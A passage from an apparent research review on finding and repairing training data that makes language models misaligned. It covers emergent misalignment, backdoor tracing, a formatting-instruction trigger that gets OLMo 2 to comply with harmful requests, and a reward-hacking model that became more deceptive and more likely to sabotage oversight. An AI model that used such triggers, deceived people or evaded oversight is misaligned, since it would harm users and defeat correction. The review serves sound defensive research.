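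Concept Influence beat influence functions on all four datasets. Projection difference and the vector filter also beat influence functions on the medical advice and opinions datasets, where the bad answers resemble the behaviour that the judge scores. On the flawed maths dataset, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the bad examples, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. We would roughly expect this from the derivation, since these two scores ignore how training on one kind of text affects the model's behaviour on another.

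A small part of a dataset can cause much of the unsafe behavior. Training on all of the insecure code data gave an evil score of about 1, while training on only the most influential examples gave a score about ten times as high.

Kowal and colleagues also tested the scores on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of human-written conversations, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 base model on the English part raised its MT-Bench score from 38 to 67 out of 100, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to about 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result. Training on only the 5% of examples it ranked safest produced the same MT-Bench score of 67 with an evil score of 0.8.

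Encouragingly, the method that needs the least compute did best on real data, but the effect is small, since even 2.3 is very low on a scale of 100. Kowal and colleagues observe that safety gets worse with more training data, so some of the improvement may come from training on only a twentieth of the data.

### Whether a text classifier would do as well

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared influence functions with WildGuard, a classifier that uses only the text of requests and responses. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on datasets containing only wrong advice about cars, careers or education, so the task was to find the worst examples among thousands of bad ones.

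After training on all the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test questions. Removing a random 20% of the examples made little difference. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard considered most harmful had no significant effect. A language model that rated the examples for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence was also less useful than influence functions. The researchers could not work out what made the influential examples so influential.

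A developer is more likely to have a mixture of good and bad examples. On an equal mixture, WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence functions. Filtering with WildGuard now also changed the misalignment rate, but Paulo and colleagues still judged influence functions the better filter.

Rosser and Lee came to a different conclusion in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026). They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each of several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained the model on the rest each time.

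| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similar shift in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the text | 97% | 0.0% |

The activation method selects training examples whose activations shifted during fine-tuning in the same direction as the activations for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour. It removed slightly fewer bad examples than influence functions did, but left half as much misalignment. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that some bad examples matter much more than others. The language model did best because it found nearly all of the bad examples.

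When the bad examples are recognisable, a developer should probably start with a language model that reads them. Internal scores seem more useful for ranking examples that all look equally bad, but developers may have to recompute them for each model. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from different training runs of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between most pairs of models, the correlation was only 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and for the other two datasets it was sometimes negative.

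Internal scores could also be good for finding backdoors, because we may not know what a text classifier should look for. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepT, which starts from an observed bad answer and searches for training examples that resemble it internally. For each text, RepT joins the activation at the last token of the prompt to the gradient of the error with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, the same kind of gradient as g above. It then ranks the training examples by their cosine similarity to the bad answer.

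When the researchers planted backdoor examples in the fine-tuning data of Llama 2 7B, 99.9% of the 100 examples ranked highest by RepT, an attribution method, were planted ones. None of the six other attribution methods got above 8.5%. For planted harmful examples, RepT got 99.6% and the next best method 42.5%. The planted examples all served one narrow purpose, which may have made them easy to group together, and the comparison did not include a classifier that reads the text. RepT also can't trace a backdoor until the developer has seen it in action.

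### Ordinary examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. A toxicity filter can't catch the examples responsible, because they aren't toxic. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LARF, a method designed to find them.

LARF first looks for the layer that most affects refusals. It scales the weights of one layer at a time up or down by 10% or 20%, and counts how often the model refuses a set of harmless requests that it is prone to reject. The layer where scaling changes this count the most is the "safety-sensitive" layer, which was layer 13 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and layer 18 in Qwen2.5.

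The method then takes a set of harmful requests and pairs each with a refusal and with a harmful answer. It averages the chosen layer's activations for the refusals to get r_safe, and for the harmful answers to get r_unsafe. A training example with activation r gets this score:

score = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe)

where cos is cosine similarity. This is equivalent to scaling every activation to length one and measuring it along a single fixed direction. LARF is therefore a kind of vector filter, and likewise ignores what the model would have written itself.

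Li and colleagues tested LARF on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 3.5% on HarmBench. Fine-tuning on 1,000 random Alpaca examples raised this to 18.5%, and fine-tuning on the 1,000 with the highest LARF scores raised it to 39%. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples lowered it to 0%. Examples selected by Bi-Anchoring, an earlier method that compares gradients, raised the rate to only 12.5%, though on Llama 3 Bi-Anchoring was about as good as LARF. LARF took half an hour on one GPU, while Bi-Anchoring took three hours on four.

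These figures come from training on only the most extreme examples. A developer would more likely remove the worst ones and train on everything else, which helps much less. Li and colleagues removed 2,000 of the 10,000 examples in datasets on programming, medicine and maths, and fine-tuned three models on each. Removing the examples LARF selected lowered the attack success rate by at most six percentage points compared with removing 2,000 at random. In five of the nine cases, the improvement was less than one point. Performance on the intended tasks hardly changed.

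In the Alpaca dataset, the examples that LARF flagged were about two and a half times as long as average, and between 52% and 87% of them answered point by point, compared with 28% of the whole dataset. The researchers suggest that refusals are usually short, so training on long lists weakens the model's tendency to refuse. If so, a developer might get a similar benefit by limiting long answers in list form, which doesn't require access to the model's activations. The researchers did not compare LARF with this approach.

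### Delete the bad examples or correct them

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, found that correcting harmful training examples worked better than deleting them. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 6,800 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary conversations. Epifano chose some of the bad examples at random and either deleted them or replaced their answers with correct ones of similar length and format, written by another language model. With no changes to the data, 28.5% of the fine-tuned model's coherent answers to open-ended questions were misaligned.

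| Share of bad examples treated | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, which were too few to establish a difference at 10%. The advantage of correction was statistically significant at 25% and 50%. The model also answered new medical questions better after correction than after deletion.

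The comparison puts deletion at a disadvantage because Epifano kept the number of training steps constant, so the model saw the remaining examples more often after deletion. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples reduced the model's exposure to bad advice by only about 14%, while correcting the same number reduced it by 25%. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Paulo and colleagues found almost no difference when they kept the number of steps constant in their own deletion experiments.

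Correction also adds good medical advice, which matters more. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, about midway between the rates for deletion and correction. So roughly half of correction's advantage may come from having more good medical data, and the other half from correcting the bad answers themselves. The evidence for the second half is weaker, because the remaining gap was not statistically significant in three further runs. Rewording the bad answers without correcting them showed no clear benefit.

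Correcting bad examples also worked better than deleting them by 5.1 percentage points on a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and by 14.9 points on risky financial advice. In another experiment, Epifano trained a model on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples did not change how much the model cheated. Replacing them with honest solutions lowered its cheating score from 63.5 to about 42 out of 100. The original model scored 20.9.

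Deletion does work if it is nearly complete. The language model in Rosser and Lee's experiment removed 97% of the bad examples, and the misalignment disappeared. But partial deletion can leave enough bad examples to misalign the model. In the experiments with wrong advice, training on a random 5% of the data made OLMo slightly more misaligned than training on the full dataset did. Correction therefore seems most valuable when the developer expects to miss many bad examples, or when the questions are worth keeping.

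Epifano also compared two ways of choosing which 685 examples to correct. Correcting the examples a language model rated most harmful reduced misalignment to 22.3%, and correcting the ones an attribution method ranked highest reduced it to 25.1%. The attribution scores took about 12 hours to compute on an H100 GPU, while the language model's ratings cost a few dollars.

Some behaviours persist however well the developer chooses which examples to delete. Rosser and Lee studied seven that OLMo 3 7B shows after fine-tuning, including putting text in bold, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used a small version of the model's fine-tuning, with 25,000 examples. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour generally reduced it no more than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained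 phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say this any less. Even removing the bold formatting from every example did not stop the model from using it.

Their best guess is that the model had already learned these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings the persona out. Training only on programming problems produced most of the habits. Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples chosen by a probe or a language model did make the model refuse less. Careless filtering could therefore delete the examples that teach a model to refuse.

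Replacing answers may still work in some cases where deletion fails. Epifano cites an experiment on Gemini by Engels and Nanda, in which replacing the answers to a small set of prompts with answers from another model removed two of three traits, while dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. For OLMo 2's preference data, swapping the labels on pairs of answers worked better than deleting the pairs only when researchers changed many pairs. A developer who can't find the bad examples could try preventative steering during fine-tuning.

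### Check for misalignment after training, and repair it

Screening can miss things, so it is worth checking the fine-tuned model as well. Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, found a feature inside GPT-4o that can give an early warning of emergent misalignment. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of the model, and then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data:

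1. They ran both versions on 44 test questions and picked out the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased the most.
2. They steered the original model with each of these features, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making its answers incoherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models made them behave better.
3. They looked at the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly, to work out what it represented.

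The feature with the largest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Others among the ten concern sarcasm and satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by saying that GPT-4o learned to represent such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers about cars or medicine strengthens one of them because this makes those answers more likely. The character then behaves badly in other conversations too.

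The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the proportion of bad ones to see how early the feature responds. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This is probably the best evidence that the feature can pick up a problem that an ordinary test would miss.

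Still, the researchers found the feature by studying models they knew were misaligned, with questions they knew would reveal it. They acknowledge that this is an easy case and that finding an unknown problem could be much harder. The feature also shows that something is wrong without identifying which examples caused it. When the bad data is recognisably bad, a language model could have found it before training.

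Further training on good data can quickly reverse this kind of misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps, or 120 examples by their count, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. After the same number of steps on correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned.

Epifano compared different kinds of repair data on the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice. A short round of training on corrected versions of the bad examples reduced misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%, and training on correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5%. Training on the same number of ordinary conversations reduced it only to 14.9%. A developer who knows the topic of the bad data may therefore be able to repair the model without finding the individual examples.

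The problem may not have gone away. After further training, the GPT-4o model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject may mainly suppress the broader misbehaviour rather than undo what the model learned. Epifano did not test whether the repair survives further training, and other researchers have questioned how robust such repairs are.

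## Find and repair faulty preference data

A model that refuses harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning may refuse fewer of them after preference training. This happened to OLMo 2, although nobody meant to teach it to comply. Its developer published the preference data and the checkpoints from before and after preference training, so other researchers could look for the examples responsible, change them and retrain the model.

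### How preference pairs teach a model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer. DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before preference training, π₀:

margin = β × (log [π(accepted) / π₀(accepted)] − log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

Here π(accepted) is the probability the model gives to the accepted answer, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. Training increases the margin, so the accepted answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

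*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal result of training, in which the model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, and faulty pairs give compliance a reward 3β higher than refusal. Since exp(3) is about 20, the trained model would comply about 17% of the time.

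A preference pair marks one answer as better without recording why. If the accepted answers also tend to be longer, or to comply where the rejected ones refuse, the model can also learn to write longer answers or to refuse less.

### The fault in OLMo 2

OLMo 2's preference data contains 378,341 pairs. To make them, its developers sampled answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected one. When GPT-4o graded a compliant answer to a harmful request above a refusal, the resulting pair could teach OLMo 2 to comply with such requests.

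*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model almost never complied with harmful requests before DPO. Afterwards it still refused most of them, but it had unexpectedly become more likely to comply if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. For example, the DPO model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", it complied 95% of the time.

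That example is extreme. On 120 prompts of this kind from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the average rate of harmful answers was 7.63%. The 32-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers about 25% of the time. Ordinary safety tests can easily miss this problem because they usually present a harmful request without a formatting instruction.

### Trace the fault to individual pairs

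Xiao and Aranguri represented both the change in behaviour and each training pair as a vector, then compared the two. They computed all the activations with the checkpoint from before DPO:

1. For a prompt that the two checkpoints answer differently, run both answers through the earlier checkpoint and average the activations over each answer's tokens. The *behaviour vector* is the average for the new answer minus the average for the old one.
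2. For each training pair, do the same with the accepted and rejected answers. The *datapoint vector* is the accepted average minus the rejected average.
3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their datapoint vectors and the behaviour vector.

This resembles the projection difference used to screen fine-tuning data, but with the rejected answer in place of the model's own.

In a two-dimensional example with invented figures, a harmful answer averages (5, 6) and a refusal (2, 2), so the behaviour vector is (3, 4).

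| Training pair | Accepted answer | Rejected answer | Datapoint vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers an insult to a refusal | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Prefers a refusal to an insult | (1, 1) | (5, 4) | (−4, −3) | −0.96 |
| Prefers a long maths answer to a short one | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) | 0.18 |

The first pair should strengthen the behaviour and the second should weaken it. Switching a pair's labels exactly reverses its vector, so relabelling is a natural repair.

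A single behaviour vector also reflects the topic of its prompt, so the researchers averaged 150 of them. Grok, another language model, wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the 150 that drew harmful answers only from the DPO model and only when a formatting instruction was included. They used activations from layer 20, where the averaged vector worked well for steering. Adding the vector to the earlier checkpoint raised the rate of harmful answers from about 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction but had little effect on requests without one, so the vector represents something more specific than general harmfulness.

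### Remove the pairs or switch their labels

Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint to test whether the top-ranked pairs caused the fault, which steering does not show. They compared their ranking with rankings from LESS, a gradient-based method related to influence functions, and from GPT-5-mini, which rated how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. For each retrained model, they sampled 100 answers to each of the 120 test prompts. GPT-5-mini also judged these answers and agreed with a human on 90.6% of a sample of 500.

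The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, which was 7.63% with the original data.

| Ranking method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Language model | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
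| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

The activation method gave the lowest rate at 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, both for removing pairs and for switching their labels. But gradients and the language model did better when only 3,000 pairs were removed. At each method's best removal size, the rates are fairly close at 2.86%, 3.10% and 3.48%. The reported uncertainty covers variation between test prompts but not between training runs, and random removal alone gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%. The activation method has a clearer advantage when switching 30,000 labels.

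Switching also damages other abilities. The model scored 72.5% on GSM8K maths problems with the original data, 72.9% after removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by activations, and 68.2% after switching them. Switching 30,000 random pairs lowered the score to 68.5%, so the loss seems to come from reversing so many labels rather than from the choice of pairs. Random switching also reduced harmful answers to 4.96%, so part of the safety improvement may come from weakening preference training in general.

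Some of the supposedly faulty pairs may not be faulty. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a later account of the study from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, shows the five top-ranked pairs. In one of them, the preferred response is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected response is a refusal. Some developers would want their model to write that poem. Refusals of safe prompts on XSTest rose from 6.8% to 9.2% after removing the suspicious pairs and to 11.2% after switching them, although the uncertainty is about two percentage points either way. A sensible compromise might be to switch the pairs that a reviewer confirms are wrong and remove the other suspicious ones, but Xiao and Aranguri did not test this.

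### What the ranking costs

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts that the activation and gradient methods used, which the language-model ranking did not need. To find them, the researchers sampled 100 answers from each checkpoint for each of 8,000 candidate prompts, both with and without a formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini had to rate the resulting 3.2 million answers, over four times as many as it rated to rank the dataset. Activations are therefore the cheapest option only for a developer who already has good examples of the fault or can find them with a much smaller search.

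The language model might also have done better with a different prompt. It rated toxicity, and adding instruction-following to the prompt did not improve its results overall. Neither prompt directly covered the pattern that Xiao and Aranguri describe in the top-ranked pairs, where the accepted answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses it. In Rosser and Lee's test on fine-tuning data, a language model beat a similar activation method.

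### Remove a source model's data

Another repair is to remove answers from the language models that contributed the most bad ones. For each of the 20 source models, Xiao and Aranguri calculated the share of its accepted answers that appeared in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. They then removed every pair that included an answer from any of the four models with the highest shares.

This produced the lowest rate in the study, 1.17%, with no loss on GSM8K. The four models were picked with a variant of the activation ranking that scores each pair by its closest match among the 150 behaviour vectors instead of by their average. Ranking by the averaged vector picked a slightly different four models, and removing their data gave 2.33%. The language model's choice gave 3.03% and the gradient method's choice 3.28%.

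These repairs removed very different amounts of data. The four models behind the 1.17% figure wrote 92,622 of the accepted answers, about a quarter of the dataset, while the four that the language model picked wrote only 32,099. Xiao and Aranguri don't report a control that removed four randomly chosen models, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right ones. Fewer than 2% of any source's accepted answers were among the top 3,000, so most of the discarded data was probably harmless. Removing whole models may still be practical when a developer can generate replacement data from other models.

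All the retraining experiments concern one harmful behaviour in one model family. Xiao and Aranguri explain that they needed the training data and intermediate checkpoints, which developers of other competitive open models do not release.

### Find faults that nobody was looking for

The ranking requires examples of the fault, but a developer may not know that the fault exists. Xiao and Aranguri therefore also compared random user prompts with random training pairs. They computed a behaviour vector for each prompt and a datapoint vector for each pair, this time joining the activations from all layers. They arranged the cosine similarities in a grid, with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair, and used Ward's method, a clustering algorithm, to group similar rows and similar columns. A block of high values marks a group of prompts whose answers changed in the direction that a group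 of pairs encourages.

In a sample of 350 prompts and 350 preference pairs, one block showed that the model had learned to put titles in bold, and another that it had learned to give longer replies to greetings. The researchers confirmed both with separate tests. The DPO model used about six times as many bold markers as before, and its replies to greetings averaged 34 tokens instead of 20. A third block linked preference pairs in which the preferred response complied to harmful requests that only the DPO model answered. The same kinds of block appeared in other random samples.

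The paper presents the formatting fault as a discovery made by clustering, but according to Goodfire's later account, the researchers first noticed it among LMSYS prompts with an unusual format. They do not claim that clustering alone would have found it. The relevant block mixed requests that had formatting instructions with ordinary harmful requests, so someone inspecting it would have learned that DPO had made the model more compliant but might have missed what triggered the change.

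OLMo 3 is a better test. The researchers used clustering to identify harmful role-play prompts, then sampled new answers to them. Of these answers, 39.3% were harmful before DPO and 70.0% after. The prompts came from a block selected because the two checkpoints behaved differently on it, so the increase across all role-play prompts may be smaller.

This kind of clustering requires a model that has already been through DPO. Bhalla and colleagues tried to predict the changes before training. They used Dolci, the preference dataset for OLMo 3, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. Their main method works as follows:

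1. Run both answers in each pair through the model and an SAE, and group the features that tend to be active together into concepts.
2. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in *either* answer, ignoring which answer contains them.
3. For each group of pairs, measure whether a concept appears more often in the accepted answers than in the rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset.

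If the second step took into account which answer contained a concept, it would sort the pairs by the same difference that the third step measures. Comparing the pairs with the rest of the dataset accounts for general differences, such as accepted answers being longer and so activating more features.

The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed after DPO (R² = 0.9). A second method, which starts from a type of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues expected a lower R² for this method because many of the prompt groups contain only about 0.1% of the data. They measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, so the figures don't measure how well the predictions hold for other kinds of prompt.

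The method found pairs in Dolci whose preferred response complied with a harmful request presented as fiction, and DPO lowered the model's safety score. Ai2 (2026), which develops OLMo, attributes part of the decline to such pairs. Another group of pairs taught the model to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behavior that developers would be unlikely to test for in advance.

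Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that it can be fully repaired. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that targeted changes to the data or training prevented the loss of safety while keeping a similar improvement in general performance. But such changes only partly reduced two other faults, made-up web links in answers on sensitive topics and flattery in response to nonsensical physics questions. Goodfire, which sells a product that uses these techniques, argues that its method directly measures what training will teach, while a language model reading the data would have to guess. The high R² shows that the measurement is informative, but not that a good language model reading the data would have missed the same faults.

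### Repair the data behind a reward model

In RLHF, a faulty preference pair can distort every score the reward model gives. In *SAFER*, first released in July 2025, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to look for such pairs. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, and an SAE with 16,384 features on the reward models' activations. They trained the SAE first on general text and then on the last token of each sentence in the safety data, where they expected the activations to summarise the context.

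Each feature gets a score:

feature score = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ is the feature's total activation over the accepted answers, h⁻ is its total over the rejected ones, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across features. C prevents rare features from getting extreme scores. If C is 400, a feature with totals of 900 and 300 scores 600/1,600 = 0.375. A feature with totals of 2 and 0 scores about 0.005, but would score 1 without C.

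GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-scoring features were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the top rating. For each answer, they added up the activations of the features that favour accepted answers, subtracted those of the features that favour rejected ones, and divided the result by the answer's length. A pair's score is the accepted answer's value minus the rejected answer's. A low score suggests that the less safe answer was accepted.

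Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pairs to improve the reward model. To test whether the scores identify influential pairs, they also reversed the labels of the *highest*-scoring pairs, which should make the reward model less safe. The table shows the smaller model's results on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. When trained on the original data, the smaller model scored 92.30 for safety and 89.39 for ordinary chat.

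| Ranking method | Safety after removing 4% | Safety after reversing 5% | Chat after reversing 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.97 | 92.84 | 84.08 |
| Difference in reward | 92.84 | 77.70 | 57.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.57 | 91.89 | 76.82 |
| SAE without the safety training | 90.27 | 73.78 | 87.99 |
| SAFER | 94.20 | 71.76 | 91.34 |

Reversing the labels on just 0.5% of the pairs, chosen with SAFER, lowered the safety score to 83.11, which shows that SAFER can find pairs that matter for safety in particular. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is less informative, because reversing the pairs it chose hurt chat far more than safety. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini was not picking out the safety-relevant pairs, which a better prompt or a stronger model might do.

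Removing bad pairs helps much less. Removing 4% gave a gain of 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one, and removing more did not help further. Shi and colleagues also tried eleven other settings on the smaller model, changing the layer, the number of features, the SAE's size and sparsity, or C. At 4% removal, all eleven gave a lower safety score than the main version, and three scored below the model trained on the original data. The best result may therefore be partly due to a lucky choice of settings.

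Shi and colleagues did not train a language model with the improved reward models. They also did not test whether correcting the labels of the lowest-scoring pairs would improve safety, so the OLMo 2 experiments are better evidence for relabelling as a repair.

Some low-scoring pairs are good data. In one pair, which scores −1.39, the user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The accepted answer gives writing advice, and the rejected one is a refusal to help with poisoning. If a developer removes many pairs like this, the reward model loses examples that teach it not to reward needless refusals.

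## Fine-tune with an unwanted trait's direction added or removed

A developer may have to fine-tune on data that could teach a bad trait, because screening missed some of the bad examples or because the same examples also teach something useful. The developer can keep the data and change what the model learns from it. Preventative steering adds the trait's direction to the activations during training, and concept ablation fine-tuning removes it. Inoculation prompting asks for the bad trait in the training prompt instead of editing the activations. The developer removes the vector, the ablation or the prompt before deployment, so the finished model runs without any intervention, unlike a model steered after training.

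### Add the direction during training

Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in the work that introduced persona vectors. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, used it to stop Qwen2.5-7B from learning to be evil:

1. They computed a persona vector for evil, v, at each layer, from answers that the model gave to the same questions when told to be evil and when told to be helpful. They kept only the pairs in which a judge model scored the evil answer at least 50 out of 100 for evil and the helpful one less than 50.
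2. They fine-tuned the model on 4,681 evil answers, adding the vector to the residual stream at layer 20 of 28, for every token:

   steered activation = h + εv

Here h is the ordinary activation and ε is the strength, usually 2. Training on the data updated the LoRA weights while the vector stayed fixed. The model was then tested without the vector.

This takes little extra compute, and a training run lasted about 15 minutes on one GPU.

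Adding evil to prevent evil sounds backwards, but a one-dimensional example with invented figures shows why it can work. Suppose the model's activations start with a score, s, of 2 along the trait's direction, and the model predicts the evil training answers best at a score of 7. Its error is then something like:

error = ½(s + ε − 7)²

The gradient with respect to s is s + ε − 7. Training moves s against the gradient until s + ε = 7, so the model's score is 7 − ε once the developer removes the vector.

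| Amount added, ε | Score when training starts | Change that training makes | Score without the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +5 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| −3 | −1 | +8 | 10 |

Adding 5 units of the direction during fine-tuning already puts the activations where they must be to produce the training answers, so the weights don't need to change. Adding 6 units moves the activations too far, so training shifts them back and leaves the model slightly less evil than it was before. Subtracting the direction leaves the model more evil than ordinary fine-tuning does, because training must also compensate for the subtraction.

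### Whether the explanation holds

Before fine-tuning, Grant and colleagues measured the direction in which the evil data would push the model's activations. Its cosine similarity with the evil vector was 0.012 without steering and −0.021 with steering at strength 2, so steering changed the push from towards evil to away from it. Steering with a random vector of the same length did not cause this reversal.

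Only weak preventative steering fits the explanation often given for the method, that the vector "explains away" the trait by making the evil answers less surprising and so leaving less to learn. The model's error on the evil data was lowest at strength 0.75, and at strength 2 it was higher than with no steering. Yet the fine-tuned model's evil score kept falling as the strength increased, from 92 without steering to 63 at strength 1, 33 at strength 2, and 3 at strength 9. At the strengths that protect the model well, training seems to push back against the vector, as in the third row of the table.

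The example also implies that the final score depends on ε and not on where the model started. Grant and colleagues tested something close to this by taking a model they had already made evil and training it further on the same data. At each steering strength, steering lowered the evil score almost as much as it had when they started from the original model, and the reductions differed by at most 2.8 points.

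Evidence for the last row comes from Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it *away* from a misaligned persona. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, averaged over three training runs. Steering along random directions did not raise the rate. A developer who steers with the wrong sign during fine-tuning can therefore roughly double the rate of misaligned answers.

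Grant and colleagues also changed the gradient directly, without steering. When they forced its component along the evil vector to point away from evil, one pass through the evil data produced an evil score of 0.5 instead of 90. Forcing it towards evil on harmless data produced a score of 98, although the answers also became much less coherent. The direction of this component clearly matters, but it doesn't fully explain how preventative steering protects the model. Deleting the component during preventative steering raised the evil score from 24 to 43, which weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it.

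After preventative steering at strength 2, the model's activations extended less far along the evil vector than the original model's did, but its evil score was 33, compared with 0 for the original. This is another sign that the model must have learned some of the behaviour in a way that a single direction doesn't capture.

### Ask for the trait in the prompt instead

Inoculation prompting is a simpler alternative. The developer adds an instruction such as "Show malice in your answers" to the training examples and leaves it out after training. The model can then learn to give evil answers in response to the instruction instead of learning to be evil in general. The developer needs no persona vector and can use a fine-tuning service that gives no access to activations.

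To compare the two methods fairly, Grant and colleagues wrote the evil answers in capital letters and chose settings at which the model still picked up roughly half of that harmless habit under each method. For inoculation, this meant drawing one of three prompts at random for each example. They then used these settings on the ordinary evil data. The evil score was 92 with no protection, 33 with preventative steering and 32 with inoculation. On milder data, the scores were 34, 1 and 2, in the same order.

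Results varied on other models and traits. Inoculation held Llama 3.1 8B's evil score to 1, while preventative steering left it at 56. On data that taught Qwen2.5-7B to hallucinate, inoculation lowered the trait score from 99 to 61, and preventative steering lowered it to 86. Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits, including overconfidence and formality, in 5% of the data for training Llama 3.1 8B. Both methods substantially reduced the traits, as did changing the reward, but filtering tokens was less reliable for traits that spread across a whole answer.

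There is little evidence, then, that using the model's internals prevents a new trait better than writing a prompt does. Preventative steering has a clearer advantage when the model already has the trait. In the experiment that started from an evil model, steering at strength 2 lowered the score by 61 points compared with further training without protection, while inoculation lowered it by less than one point. Inoculation works better with a single fixed prompt than with several, but on a mildly evil model a single prompt still lowered the score by only 5 points, while steering lowered it by 28.

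The gradients suggest a reason for the difference. Inoculation made the evil answers easier to predict and brought the push towards evil close to zero without reversing it, so it can leave the model with less to learn but puts little pressure on it to unlearn. Deleting the gradient's component along the evil vector did not change inoculation's protection, so inoculation must work mainly in some other way.

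Inoculation also depends on finding a prompt that brings out the trait before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to do this in tests on emergent misalignment, possibly because the model refused to follow them. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

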